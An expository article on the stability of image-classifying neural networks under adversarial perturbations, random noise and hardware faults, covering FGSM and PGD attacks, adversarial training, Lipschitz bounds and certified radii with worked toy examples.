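# Stability of Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Perturbations, Noise and Hardware Faults: What Stability Analysis Measures

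## Background: perturbations, faults and the outputs they change

A deep neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "panda", through a long sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. Engineers call a network stable when small disturbances change its output little. For example, an attacker may alter a picture so that the network mislabels it, a camera sensor adds noise, and a damaged memory cell can change one of the numbers that make up the network. Researchers measure the effects of these disturbances in different ways, and a network that does well on one measure may do badly on another.

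The subject took its present form on 21 December 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues posted *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for very small changes that would make it misclassify them. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the changes were so small that people could not see the difference. The altered pictures often fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data, so a fluke in one training run could not fully explain the errors. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard asked which classifiers share this instability, whether training can remove it, and how it differs from sensitivity to random noise.

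### The network as a function

Write x for the input, a list of n numbers, and W for the weights, the numbers that training sets. The network processes x in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants b, and applies a nonlinear function σ to every entry:

h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on.

The entries of h₁ and h₂ are the activations of the network's neurons. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

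Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, separate two stages of the output, and the separation matters for everything that follows. The last layer produces one score zₖ for each class k (the literature also calls these scores logits). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ)), for m classes.

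The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. This class also has the highest score, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. The margin is the predicted class's score minus the second-highest score. A disturbance changes the label when it makes another class's score higher than that of the originally predicted class.

A toy network with three pixels, two neurons and two classes is enough to show most of the ideas. Let the neurons be

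u = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃) and v = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 0.9),

and let class A have the score 0.7 + 4v and class B the score u. For the grey input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), u is 0.5 and v is 0. Class A scores 0.7 and class B 0.5, so the label is A, the margin is 0.2, and softmax gives A a probability of 55%.

### How large is a small change?

The two most common measures of a perturbation's size are the ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ norms. The ℓ₂ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single entry. If three pixels change by (0.1, −0.2, 0.2), the ℓ₂ norm is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.2. If only one pixel changes, by 0.3, both norms are 0.3, so the two perturbations have the same ℓ₂ norm but different ℓ∞ norms.

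The ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ norms can rank two changes to a real image in opposite orders. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Shifting every value by 4/255, a common limit in experiments, gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.016 and an ℓ₂ norm of about 6.1. Switching one value from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 in both, so this change is larger than the faint shift across the whole image when measured by ℓ∞ but smaller when measured by ℓ₂. Carlini and Wagner note that no such norm matches human perception perfectly.

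Accuracy and stability are separate properties. Fawzi and colleagues constructed a task in which one class of square images contains a vertical line and the other a horizontal line. Every pixel of the vertical-line images is also brighter by a small amount a, and every pixel of the horizontal-line images is darker by a. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels labels every image correctly, yet an ℓ₂ change of a√n, where n is the number of pixels, brings any image to the point where the label switches. With 25 pixels and a = 0.01, that change is 0.05, or a shift of 0.01 in each pixel. Reducing a can make the classifier arbitrarily unstable while its accuracy stays perfect. Conversely, a classifier that always outputs the same label is perfectly stable but mislabels every image of the other class.

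### Finding an adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network err. The attacker finds one using the same loss as training, L(W, x, y), a number that grows as the probability of the true label y falls. Training adjusts W to lower the loss on fixed inputs, while the attacker keeps W fixed and adjusts x to raise it. To choose the adjustment, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to x, a list of n slopes, one for each pixel.

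Szegedy and colleagues set up a full optimisation problem for every image, trading the size of the change against the loss, and had to solve it repeatedly with different trade-offs. This was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in x, no other change with ℓ∞ norm ε could raise it more.

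Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for many small pixel changes to add up to a large change in output. In a single weighted sum w·x with n weights of average magnitude m, changing each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only ε. In their tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with ε = 0.25 caused a network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

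In the toy network, the loss for label A rises when x₁ and x₂ increase and x₃ decreases. FGSM with ε = 0.1 therefore produces (0.6, 0.6, 0.4), where class A still scores 0.7 but class B now scores 0.8, so the label changes. With ε = 0.2, FGSM produces (0.7, 0.7, 0.3), where the second neuron is active and class A scores 1.5 against 1.1 for class B. The margin is 0.4, twice its starting value. The attack fails at ε = 0.2 even though (0.6, 0.6, 0.4), which changes the label, is well within the larger limit.

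Projected gradient descent (PGD) guards against such overshooting by taking several smaller steps. At each one the attacker

1. computes the gradient at the current point,
2. moves every pixel by a step size α, smaller than ε, in the direction of the gradient's sign, and
3. pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value.

In the toy network, with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the first step of PGD reaches (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) and changes the label. The second step overshoots to (0.7, 0.7, 0.3), where the slopes reverse, so the third step moves back. A careful tester therefore keeps the most damaging point found and repeats the search from several random starting points.

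Measured accuracy under attack depends considerably on the strength of the attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked one network for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. The network classified 87.3% of the clean images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Accuracy under a given attack is thus an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, and a weak attack can make the network look more stable than it is. In the best-known warning of this, Carlini and Wagner tested defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their own attacks succeeded on every image.

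Untrained networks can have this weakness too. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that, with probability at least 0.95, one gradient step can flip the output of a convolutional network (a standard design for images) with random weights. The argument is simplest for an attacker who follows the gradient continuously. With high probability, the output is at most some constant a in size, and its gradient at the input has length at least C. Within a distance 2a/C of the input, the gradient changes by no more than C/3, so its length stays at least 2C/3. Moving that distance along the gradient shifts the output by at least (2a/C)(2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. For typical inputs, this distance is of the order of the input's length divided by √n, which is tiny for an image. The proof assumes a fixed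 number of layers, limits on their widths, and a smooth σ. It doesn't cover ReLU, which isn't smooth, though Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold there too.

### Random noise and hardware faults

Random noise is a change that a tester draws from a probability distribution without regard to the network. Gaussian noise adds an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation s to each value, so large changes are rare but possible. Uniform noise draws each change evenly from the range −ε to ε. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves most values alone and sets a few to the minimum or maximum. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019) gives the usual recipe, in which each value becomes 0 with probability q/2, 255 (full brightness) with probability q/2, and otherwise stays the same.

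These distributions represent different physical causes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) associates Gaussian noise with low light, and the colour version of salt-and-pepper noise with bit errors, which corrupt the image but not the network. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses uniform noise to model the rounding of a signal to a limited number of levels.

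The same ℓ₂ norm can hide very different disturbances, as a calculation for a mid-grey image with 150,528 values shows:

| Disturbance | Setting | ℓ₂ norm | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 4/255 | 6.1 | 0.016 |
| Uniform noise | ε = 7/255 | about 6.1 | 0.027 |
| Gaussian noise | s = 4/255 | about 6.1 | about 0.07 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | q = 0.001 | about 6.1 | 0.5 |

Whether a perturbation changes the label depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose each pixel of the toy input moves up or down by 0.1 with equal chance. Only one of the eight possible outcomes, the FGSM perturbation, changes the label. With more pixels, a random perturbation almost never lines up with the gradient, and the changes to individual pixels largely cancel in a weighted sum.

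A hardware fault is a physical error that alters a stored weight or a computed value, for instance by fixing it at zero (a stuck-at-zero fault) or inverting one bit of a stored number (a bit flip). It changes the function that the machine applies to the input x but leaves x unchanged.

### Adversarial training

The main method for making networks resist adversarial perturbations is to train on them. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

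minimise over W the average of [ the maximum of L(W, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the perturbation δ within the allowance that raises the loss most. The outer part is training, which searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, for each batch of training images, the engineer runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

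PGD only approximates the inner maximum. If the maximum were exact, a small value on an image would guarantee that no allowed perturbation fools the network there. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, but it does not rule out a rare worse point. When they trained with FGSM at large ε instead, the network overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and showed no resistance to PGD.

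Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noisy MNIST images gave little or no protection against FGSM. Training on FGSM examples cut the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the error was still 86.2% after training with a random ±ε added to each pixel, and 90.4% after training with uniform noise. Zero-mean noise has, on average, no effect on a weighted sum, so it seldom produces a hard training example.

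Results have improved since then, but with some loss of accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model it included classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks with ε = 8/255. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images.

Adversarial training can make labels more stable within a small ℓ∞ distance of natural photographs without giving classifiers human category boundaries. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained with three PGD steps and ε = 4/255. The best of them kept 62.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 79.7% on clean images. Participants then chose between two labels for images generated to make pairs of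 these classifiers disagree. Each classifier matched the human choices about half the time, which is chance level, while the majority view of other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

### Three questions to ask of a stability figure

A stability score means little unless the reader knows what the disturbance acts on, how the tester chose it, and what the tester measured.

A disturbance can act on the input, the weights, or the neurons' activations. A joint perturbation changes the input and the weights at the same time. *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning* (Delattre, 2025) treats sensitivity to changes in inputs and parameters within one framework, but most of the experiments above concern only inputs.

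A perturbation can be worst-case, random, or both. An example of the last, called a combined perturbation, is random noise added to an image that already has an adversarial perturbation. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish the first two by defining adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy that any small perturbation can cause, and corruption robustness as the average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often they occur.

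The reading can be the change in the scores, a change of label, the shift in the whole probability distribution, or the accuracy over a test set. This last choice can decide which of two networks looks more stable. Suppose that the same noise pattern hits the same image in networks P and Q, both of which label the clean image A, with B as the only other class:

| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
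| Score of A minus score of B, before → after | 4.0 → 1.0 | 0.3 → −0.1 |
| Change in score difference | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Probability of A, before → after | 98% → 73% | 57% → 48% |
| Label, before → after | A → A | A → B |

Q is more stable than P when measured by the change in scores or probabilities, but less stable when measured by the change in label. Accuracy also depends on the image's true class. If the image shows B, Q's label was wrong without the noise and is correct with it.

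Such reversals also turn up in published benchmarks. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks on ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The newer ResNet-50 had a total error of 76.7 on the corrupted images, on a scale where the older AlexNet scores 100. But ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%. When they subtracted each network's clean error to leave only the errors added by corruption, the advantage of the ResNet networks disappeared. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the difference from AlexNet negligible in their abstract and a decline in the caption to their plot.

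## How far the output can move: Lipschitz constants and layer-by-layer bounds

The score changes in the example of networks P and Q came from one noise pattern on one image, whereas a Lipschitz constant covers every perturbation. It is a function's largest ratio of output change to input change, so multiplying it by the size of a perturbation gives a limit on how far the scores can move.

### Global and local constants

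Let f(x) be the list of class scores for the input x. With the ℓ₂ norm as the measure of size, the Lipschitz constant is

L = the maximum of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ / ‖x′ − x‖₂ over all pairs of different inputs x and x′.

Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, distinguishes between global and local Lipschitz constants. The global constant applies to any inputs x and x′, while a local constant applies only when both lie in a chosen region, such as a small ball around one photograph. A local constant is therefore never larger than the global one.

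Both versions depend on the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes with one row for each score and one column for each input value. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, so the spectral norm of the Jacobian at x is the fastest rate at which the scores can change as the input moves away from x. Between x and x′, the scores can move by at most the distance between the two inputs times the largest Jacobian norm on the straight line joining them. For a smooth function on a convex region, L therefore equals the largest Jacobian norm in the region, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state for a single output in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. ReLU networks have kinks, but they are linear within each of a finite number of regions, and Splittgerber shows that L is the largest matrix norm among those regions.

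The toy network from the previous section has three regions. Its scores depend only on s = x₁ + x₂ − x₃, which changes by at most √3 ≈ 1.73 per unit of ℓ₂ change in the input.

| Value of s | Score of A | Score of B | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.9 | 0.7 | s | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| above 0.9 | 0.7 + 4(s − 0.9) | s | √51 ≈ 7.14 |

The global constant is 7.14. At the grey input, s is 0.5, and an ℓ₂ change must be at least 0.4/√3 = 0.23 to reach the steep region. The local constant within a distance of 0.2 from the grey input is therefore only 1.73. The Jacobian norm at one point is not a safe substitute for L, because at the grey input it is less than a quarter of the global constant.

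### Multiplying the layers

For a deep network, nobody can list all the regions, but a simple argument gives an upper bound. Take two inputs that differ by δ. In the first layer the constants b₁ cancel, so the two results differ by W₁δ, whose length is at most ‖W₁‖‖δ‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the spectral norm. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the activations satisfy

‖h₁′ − h₁‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ ‖δ‖.

This difference now enters the second layer, where the same reasoning gives

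‖h₂′ − h₂‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖ ‖h₁′ − h₁‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ ‖δ‖.

Continuing to the last of N layers gives L ≤ ‖W_N‖ × … × ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₁‖.

Szegedy and colleagues used this product in the paper that started the field. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call it arguably the most popular bound for large networks, because each spectral norm takes little computation. The usual method, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose until the vector converges to the direction that W stretches most.

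Other nonlinear steps have their own Lipschitz constants. Luo and colleagues calculate 1/4 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped alternative to ReLU, and 1/2 for softmax, correcting earlier papers that gave 1 for both. When the scores entering softmax move by a distance d, the probabilities therefore move by at most d/2.

In the toy network, ‖W₁‖ is √6 ≈ 2.45 and ‖W₂‖ is 4. The product is 9.80, compared with a true constant of 7.14.

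### From a limit on the scores to a guarantee about the label

A limit on the scores becomes a guarantee about the label once the margin is known. If the perturbation has ℓ₂ norm ‖δ‖, the list of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖. The most damaging way to use that movement is to lower the predicted class's score by L‖δ‖/√2 and raise the runner-up's by the same amount, which narrows the gap by √2·L‖δ‖. The label therefore cannot change as long as

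‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2·L).

The right-hand side is a certified radius, a perturbation size below which the label provably does not change. With a margin of 3 and L = 6, the radius is 3/8.49 = 0.354. An upper bound on L can replace L, but gives a smaller radius.

The guarantee holds for every direction, including directions that no attack has tried, but the radius can be very small. An ℓ₂ change of 0.354, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, changes each value by about 0.0009, which is less than a quarter of one of the 255 steps of brightness. The formula does not determine whether the label changes beyond the radius.

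The toy network shows how much the choice of constant matters. At the grey input, B's score must rise by the full margin of 0.2 to change the label, which takes an ℓ₂ change to the input of 0.2/√3 ≈ 0.115.

| Constant used | Value | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 9.80 | 0.014 |
| Exact global constant | 7.14 | 0.020 |
| Exact local constant, within 0.2 of the input | 1.73 | 0.082 |
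| (True distance to the boundary) | | 0.115 |

Even with the exact local constant, the formula gives a distance that is too small by a factor of √2, because it allows for both scores changing when only B's score does.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, turned the formula into a training method. They choose a target radius c and, during training, add √2·c·L to the score of every class except the true one. The loss is then low only if the margin is large enough to certify the radius c. This makes the network less expressive. They describe the method as an interpolation between the original function and constant functions, which are perfectly stable but useless. Delattre builds limits on L into the layers and combines them with certificates obtained by adding random noise to the input.

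### Why the product is loose

The product of spectral norms is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most leads into the direction that the next layer stretches most. Take two layers with two neurons each:

W₁ = diag(2, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 3).

The first layer, diag(2, 0.1), multiplies the first entry of its input by 2 and the second by 0.1. The second layer is diag(0.1, 3). Their spectral norms are 2 and 3, so the product bound is 6. Together, however, the layers multiply the first entry by 0.2 and the second by 0.3, so they stretch no vector by more than a factor of 0.3. A ReLU between the layers can only set some of these factors to zero, so the limit of 0.3 still holds. With a margin of 3, the certified radius is 0.354 using the product bound and 7.07 using the true maximum stretch.

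*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects several reasons for such gaps and cites published tests in which the product was too large by factors from 10² to more than 10²⁰. One reason is dead neurons, which give the same output for every input. If y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), the product is a million, but z is always zero because y is never negative.

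Scaling is another reason. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. But it can change the product of spectral norms, and Kuang and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make the product arbitrarily large. Rescaling can also tighten the bound. In the example above, dividing the first neuron's incoming weight by 2 and the second's by 0.1, and adjusting the outgoing weights to match, gives W₁ = diag(1, 1) and W₂ = diag(0.2, 0.3). The product is now 0.3, the network's exact Lipschitz constant.

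Kuang and colleagues tried this on a three-layer network for MNIST with 100 neurons per layer. The plain product was 26.78. Searching for the best scaling lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a more elaborate method, reached 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds, so scaling alone achieved more than half of ECLipsE's improvement.

They also argue that a bound that is loose for an ordinary network can still be a good constraint to train under, because training can find weights for which it is nearly exact. When they trained networks under a limit on the product, using layers that output the sine and cosine of each value instead of its ReLU, the networks reached lower loss than the leading alternatives at most of the limits they tested.

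### Tighter estimates and what they cost

Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Splittgerber's algorithm divides the input space into smaller and smaller regions, discards those whose upper bound is below a value already found elsewhere, and continues until the network is linear in each remaining region. Its running time grows exponentially in the worst case, but the user can stop it at any time and still have valid upper and lower bounds. The algorithm works for several kinds of piecewise linear networks, not only those with ReLU.

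The main compromise between the exact constant and the product is a semidefinite programme, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. The standard version for neural networks, LipSDP, uses the fact that ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, which the product does not use. For example, if σ could have any slope between −1 and 1, the slope of σ(3x) − σ(2x) could reach 5. If σ's slope is always between 0 and 1, the second term can only reduce the total as x rises, so the slope is at most 3.

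LipSDP expresses this restriction as an inequality for each neuron. If the neuron's input changes by p and its output by q, then q lies between 0 and p, so q(q − p) ≤ 0. The solver gives each inequality a non-negative weight and searches for the smallest L for which the weighted inequalities together imply that the scores move by at most L‖δ‖.

These inequalities don't depend on the constants b, which determine where each neuron switches on. For example, ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) has a slope of at most 1 because both neurons switch on at x = 0. With other constants, the first neuron could be active alone, giving a slope of 3, so a method that ignores the constants cannot give a bound below 3. Kuang and colleagues show that this overestimate can grow with the number of neurons in a layer and compound from layer to layer.

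The cost of LipSDP comes from its matrix, which covers all the layers at once. ECLipsE replaces it with a sequence of small problems, one for each layer, and ECLipsE-Fast replaces each small problem with a formula. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compared these methods with a local one of their own on randomly generated networks. For a ReLU network with 20 layers of 40 neurons, they found:

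| Method | Upper bound on L | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 5,187 | not given |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 50.8 | 0.03 |
| ECLipsE | 10.6 | 22.8 |
| LipSDP | 3.19 | 51.1 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, within distance 1 of a chosen input | 0.17 | 32.2 |

LipSDP's bound is 1,600 times smaller than the layer-by-layer product, but its running time grows quickly with network size. For 25 layers of 60 neurons, LipSDP took 417 seconds and ECLipsE took 44. For 60 layers of 100 neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani had to split the network into blocks of ten layers for LipSDP and multiply the blocks' bounds. This took 16 minutes and gave a bound of 5,743, compared with 4.9 trillion for the layer-by-layer product. A bound in the thousands would still certify very little unless the margins were enormous.

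The local method runs the network on the chosen input, then bounds how far each neuron's input can move as the network's input varies within the ball. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input stays positive throughout the ball and slope 0 if it stays negative. In the toy network, a ball of radius 0.1 around the grey input lets s move by at most 0.17, so the first neuron stays on and the second stays off. The network is therefore linear throughout the ball, and the bound is exact.

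More slopes are fixed within a smaller ball, so the local bound is tighter. For a network with 5 layers of 128 neurons, the product was 67.0, while the local bound fell from 12.2 for a ball of radius 5 to 1.61 for radius 0.2. At radius 0.0016 it reached 0.235, the Jacobian norm at the centre of the ball. But a local bound can also be looser than a global one. On a 20-layer network with 10 neurons per layer, the most accurate local version gave 16.6 for a ball of radius 1, while LipSDP's global bound was 4.9.

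A local constant also complicates certificates, because it holds only inside its own ball. Xu and Sivaranjani trained an MNIST network to have small slopes. For one digit, the bound within radius 0.5 was 59.96, which certified a radius of 0.0115. Within radius 1/64, the bound was 34.9. That would have certified a radius of 0.0197, but the certificate cannot extend beyond the ball's radius of 0.0156. They therefore tried eight ball sizes for each digit and kept the best result.

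Over 20 digits, the mean certified radius was 0.0122, about six times the mean of 0.0020 from the product. Attacks still need far larger perturbations to succeed on most images. Under PGD with an ℓ₂ limit of 0.5, about 40 times the mean certified radius, the network misclassified only 4.25% of the test images, and it misclassified 1.87% even with a limit of 1/256. The true distances to misclassification lie between the certified radii and the distances at which attacks succeed. Most of the gap is probably due to loose certificates, since a well-tuned attack on a small network seldom overestimates the distance by so much.

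Recent work has mostly improved the methods that need the least computation. Syed and Hu derived several formulas that need no solver, and suggest computing all of them and keeping the smallest result. On a three-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, this lowered the bound from 18.79, for ECLipsE-Fast, to 17.32. On a random 100-layer network, the bound fell from 74.57 to 67.64, and a different formula gave the smallest bound. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses such methods to analyse machines that a network controls, and notes that ECLipsE's memory use doesn't grow with the number of layers.

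### Layers as a dynamical system

A neural network can be treated as a dynamical system, meaning one whose state changes step by step under a rule, with the activations as the state and each layer as one step. Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2020) take this view in *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* and apply Lyapunov theory, which control engineers use to prove that a machine settles down after a disturbance. This involves finding a quantity that behaves like energy and showing that it stays within limits from one step to the next, which avoids calculating the system's whole path.

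A simple choice of energy is the squared distance between the activations for the clean and perturbed inputs. If each of five layers multiplies this energy by at most 0.8, the final value is at most 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 times the first. If one of those layers instead multiplied it by 1.5, the final value would still be at most 0.61 times the first.

Rahnama and colleagues treat every layer as a nonlinear system, prove stability for each one locally, and then extend the result to the whole network. Their bounds cover changes in the output or any hidden layer caused by perturbations at the input or at a hidden layer. The argument assumes that each layer satisfies a stability condition, which depends on its weights. Rahnama and colleagues use their results to explain how spectral norm regularization, a training penalty on weight matrices with large spectral norms, reduces the effect of ℓ₂ attacks. They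 describe the bounds as tight based on experiments.

### Inputs built from a few parts

The bounds so far require no assumptions about the images. In *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*, Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018) assume that every image X is a combination of a few building blocks, X = DΓ. The columns of the matrix D, called the dictionary, are the building blocks, and Γ is a list of coefficients that are mostly zero. A linear classifier with weights w takes Γ as its input.

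Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation of ℓ₂ norm at most ε, and the classifier looks for sparse coefficients Γ̂ that reproduce the perturbed image to within ε. The argument then has three steps.

1. DΓ and DΓ̂ are both within ε of the perturbed image, so they are at most 2ε apart.
2. If the building blocks are sufficiently different from one another, two sparse lists of coefficients that produce similar images must themselves be similar, which limits ‖Γ̂ − Γ‖.
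3. The score changes by at most ‖w‖ times that distance. If this is less than the margin, the label stays the same.

To make "sufficiently different" precise, Romano and colleagues use the mutual coherence μ, the largest overlap (inner product, ignoring its sign) between two building blocks of length 1. With two classes and a smallest margin M over all the data, the label is safe if the number of non-zero coefficients in any local neighbourhood is below

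½ · (1 + (1/μ) · [1 − (2‖w‖ε/M)²]).

For μ = 0.1, ‖w‖ = 1 and M = 1, a perturbation of size 0.25 gives a limit of 4.25 active building blocks in each neighbourhood, so images with up to four are safe. At size 0.4 the limit drops to 2.3, so only images with up to two are safe.

An ordinary ReLU network is a rough way of finding the coefficients. Each layer compares its input with the building blocks, subtracts a threshold and replaces negative results with zero. Romano and colleagues prove a stability theorem for this procedure as well, but the error limit grows from layer to layer, and it is above zero even without a perturbation because the thresholds shift the coefficients. They also study basis pursuit, in which each layer solves a small optimisation problem to find sparse coefficients. Its error limit is proportional to the perturbation, but each layer multiplies the limit by 7.5 times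 the square root of the number of non-zero coefficients per patch. With four of them per patch, three layers multiply the limit by 15³ = 3,375.

In their experiments with artificial data that satisfied the assumptions, both methods tolerated more noise than the theory guaranteed. When the dictionary had more building blocks than the signal had values (150 versus 100), the noise level guaranteed for thresholding fell to zero. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small images in 100 classes), the basis pursuit networks kept higher accuracy under FGSM attacks than the ordinary ones.

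Romano and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't fully apply to these photographs. The theory assumes the true dictionary is known, but each network learned its own, and real classes may have no useful minimum margin. FGSM is also a weak attack, so the comparison supports basis pursuit only against single-step attacks.

### Measuring noise from one layer to the next

All these bounds concern the worst case. Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*, measure what typically happens instead. They take the activations a that enter a layer, add Gaussian noise in proportion to their length, and record the change in the layer's result z = Wa + b before the nonlinear step. If the noise has an average squared length of ν‖a‖² and turns z into z′, the layer's noise stability is

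β = (1/ν) · ‖z′ − z‖² / ‖z‖².

Despite its name, β is low when the layer is stable. A value of 1 means that the layer leaves the ratio of noise to signal unchanged.

Unlike the spectral norm, this measure depends on the actual activations. Take W = diag(2, 0.1) from the earlier example, with b = 0. For activations (1, 0), the layer doubles the signal but shrinks the noise in the second entry to a tenth, and β averages 0.50. For activations (0, 1), the layer shrinks the signal to a tenth but doubles the noise in the first entry, and β averages 200. The spectral norm is 2 in both cases. Noise stability can therefore show that a network amplifies its usual signals more than noise, but it gives no guarantee against an attacker.

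Morwani and colleagues used noise stability to predict how well networks would do on new, unperturbed data in a NeurIPS 2020 competition. Averaging the logarithm of β over layers and training images gave them their best overall score on the competition's hidden tasks, 6.51, which placed them fifth. A measure that combines the margin with Jacobian norms scored 4.01. On the development tasks, noise stability scored 1.45 and the combined measure scored 9.38. These mixed results make noise stability an uncertain guide even to ordinary accuracy, and the competition did not test resistance to attacks.

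### What a Lipschitz constant leaves out

A lower Lipschitz constant need not mean a more stable label, because stability also depends on the margin. On a given image, a network with L = 1 and a margin of 0.1 has a certified radius of 0.071, while one with L = 6 and a margin of 3 has a radius of 0.354, five times as large.

The constant also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies L by 10 but leaves every label the same. The margin also grows by a factor of 10, so the certified radius doesn't change. The softmax probabilities do change. At the toy network's grey input, the probability of A rises from 55% to 88%. If two networks' constants are compared without their margins, the difference may therefore reflect only the scale of their scores.

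Adding the same amount to every score can make the certified radius misleading, even though the radius takes the margin into account. Suppose 10x₁ is added to both scores of the toy network. The gap between the scores stays the same for every input, so the labels and probabilities do too. But the Jacobian norm at the grey input rises from 1.73 to 14.9, and the certified radius falls from 0.082 to 0.009, although the true distance to the boundary is still 0.115. Bounding the difference between the two scores directly, instead of the whole list, avoids this problem. Near the grey input, the score of A minus the score of B has a Lipschitz constant of √3 with or without the added term, and dividing the margin of 0.2 by √3 gives the true distance of 0.115.

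## How far an input is from a different label: worst-case, random and partly random directions

The true distance of 0.115 at the toy network's grey input is the length of the smallest ℓ₂ change that alters the label. A change this small alters the label only if it changes every pixel in the right proportions. Random noise isn't chosen to have those proportions, and an attacker may be only partly free to choose them, so the change needed to alter the label may be much larger in both cases.

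### Distance in all directions and in some of them

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. The distance to the boundary from an input x is

r = the minimum of ‖δ‖₂ over all changes δ that give x + δ a different label from x.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend this definition to a subspace S, a set of directions and all their combinations. The distance within S, written r_S, is the length of the smallest change in S that alters the label. r_S is never less than r.

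In the toy network, s = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is 0.5 at the grey input, and the label changes from A to B when s rises to 0.7.

| Pixels that may change | Smallest change that alters the label | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| All three | (0.067, 0.067, −0.067) | 0.115 |
| x₁ and x₂ | (0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.141 |
| x₁ only | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.2 |

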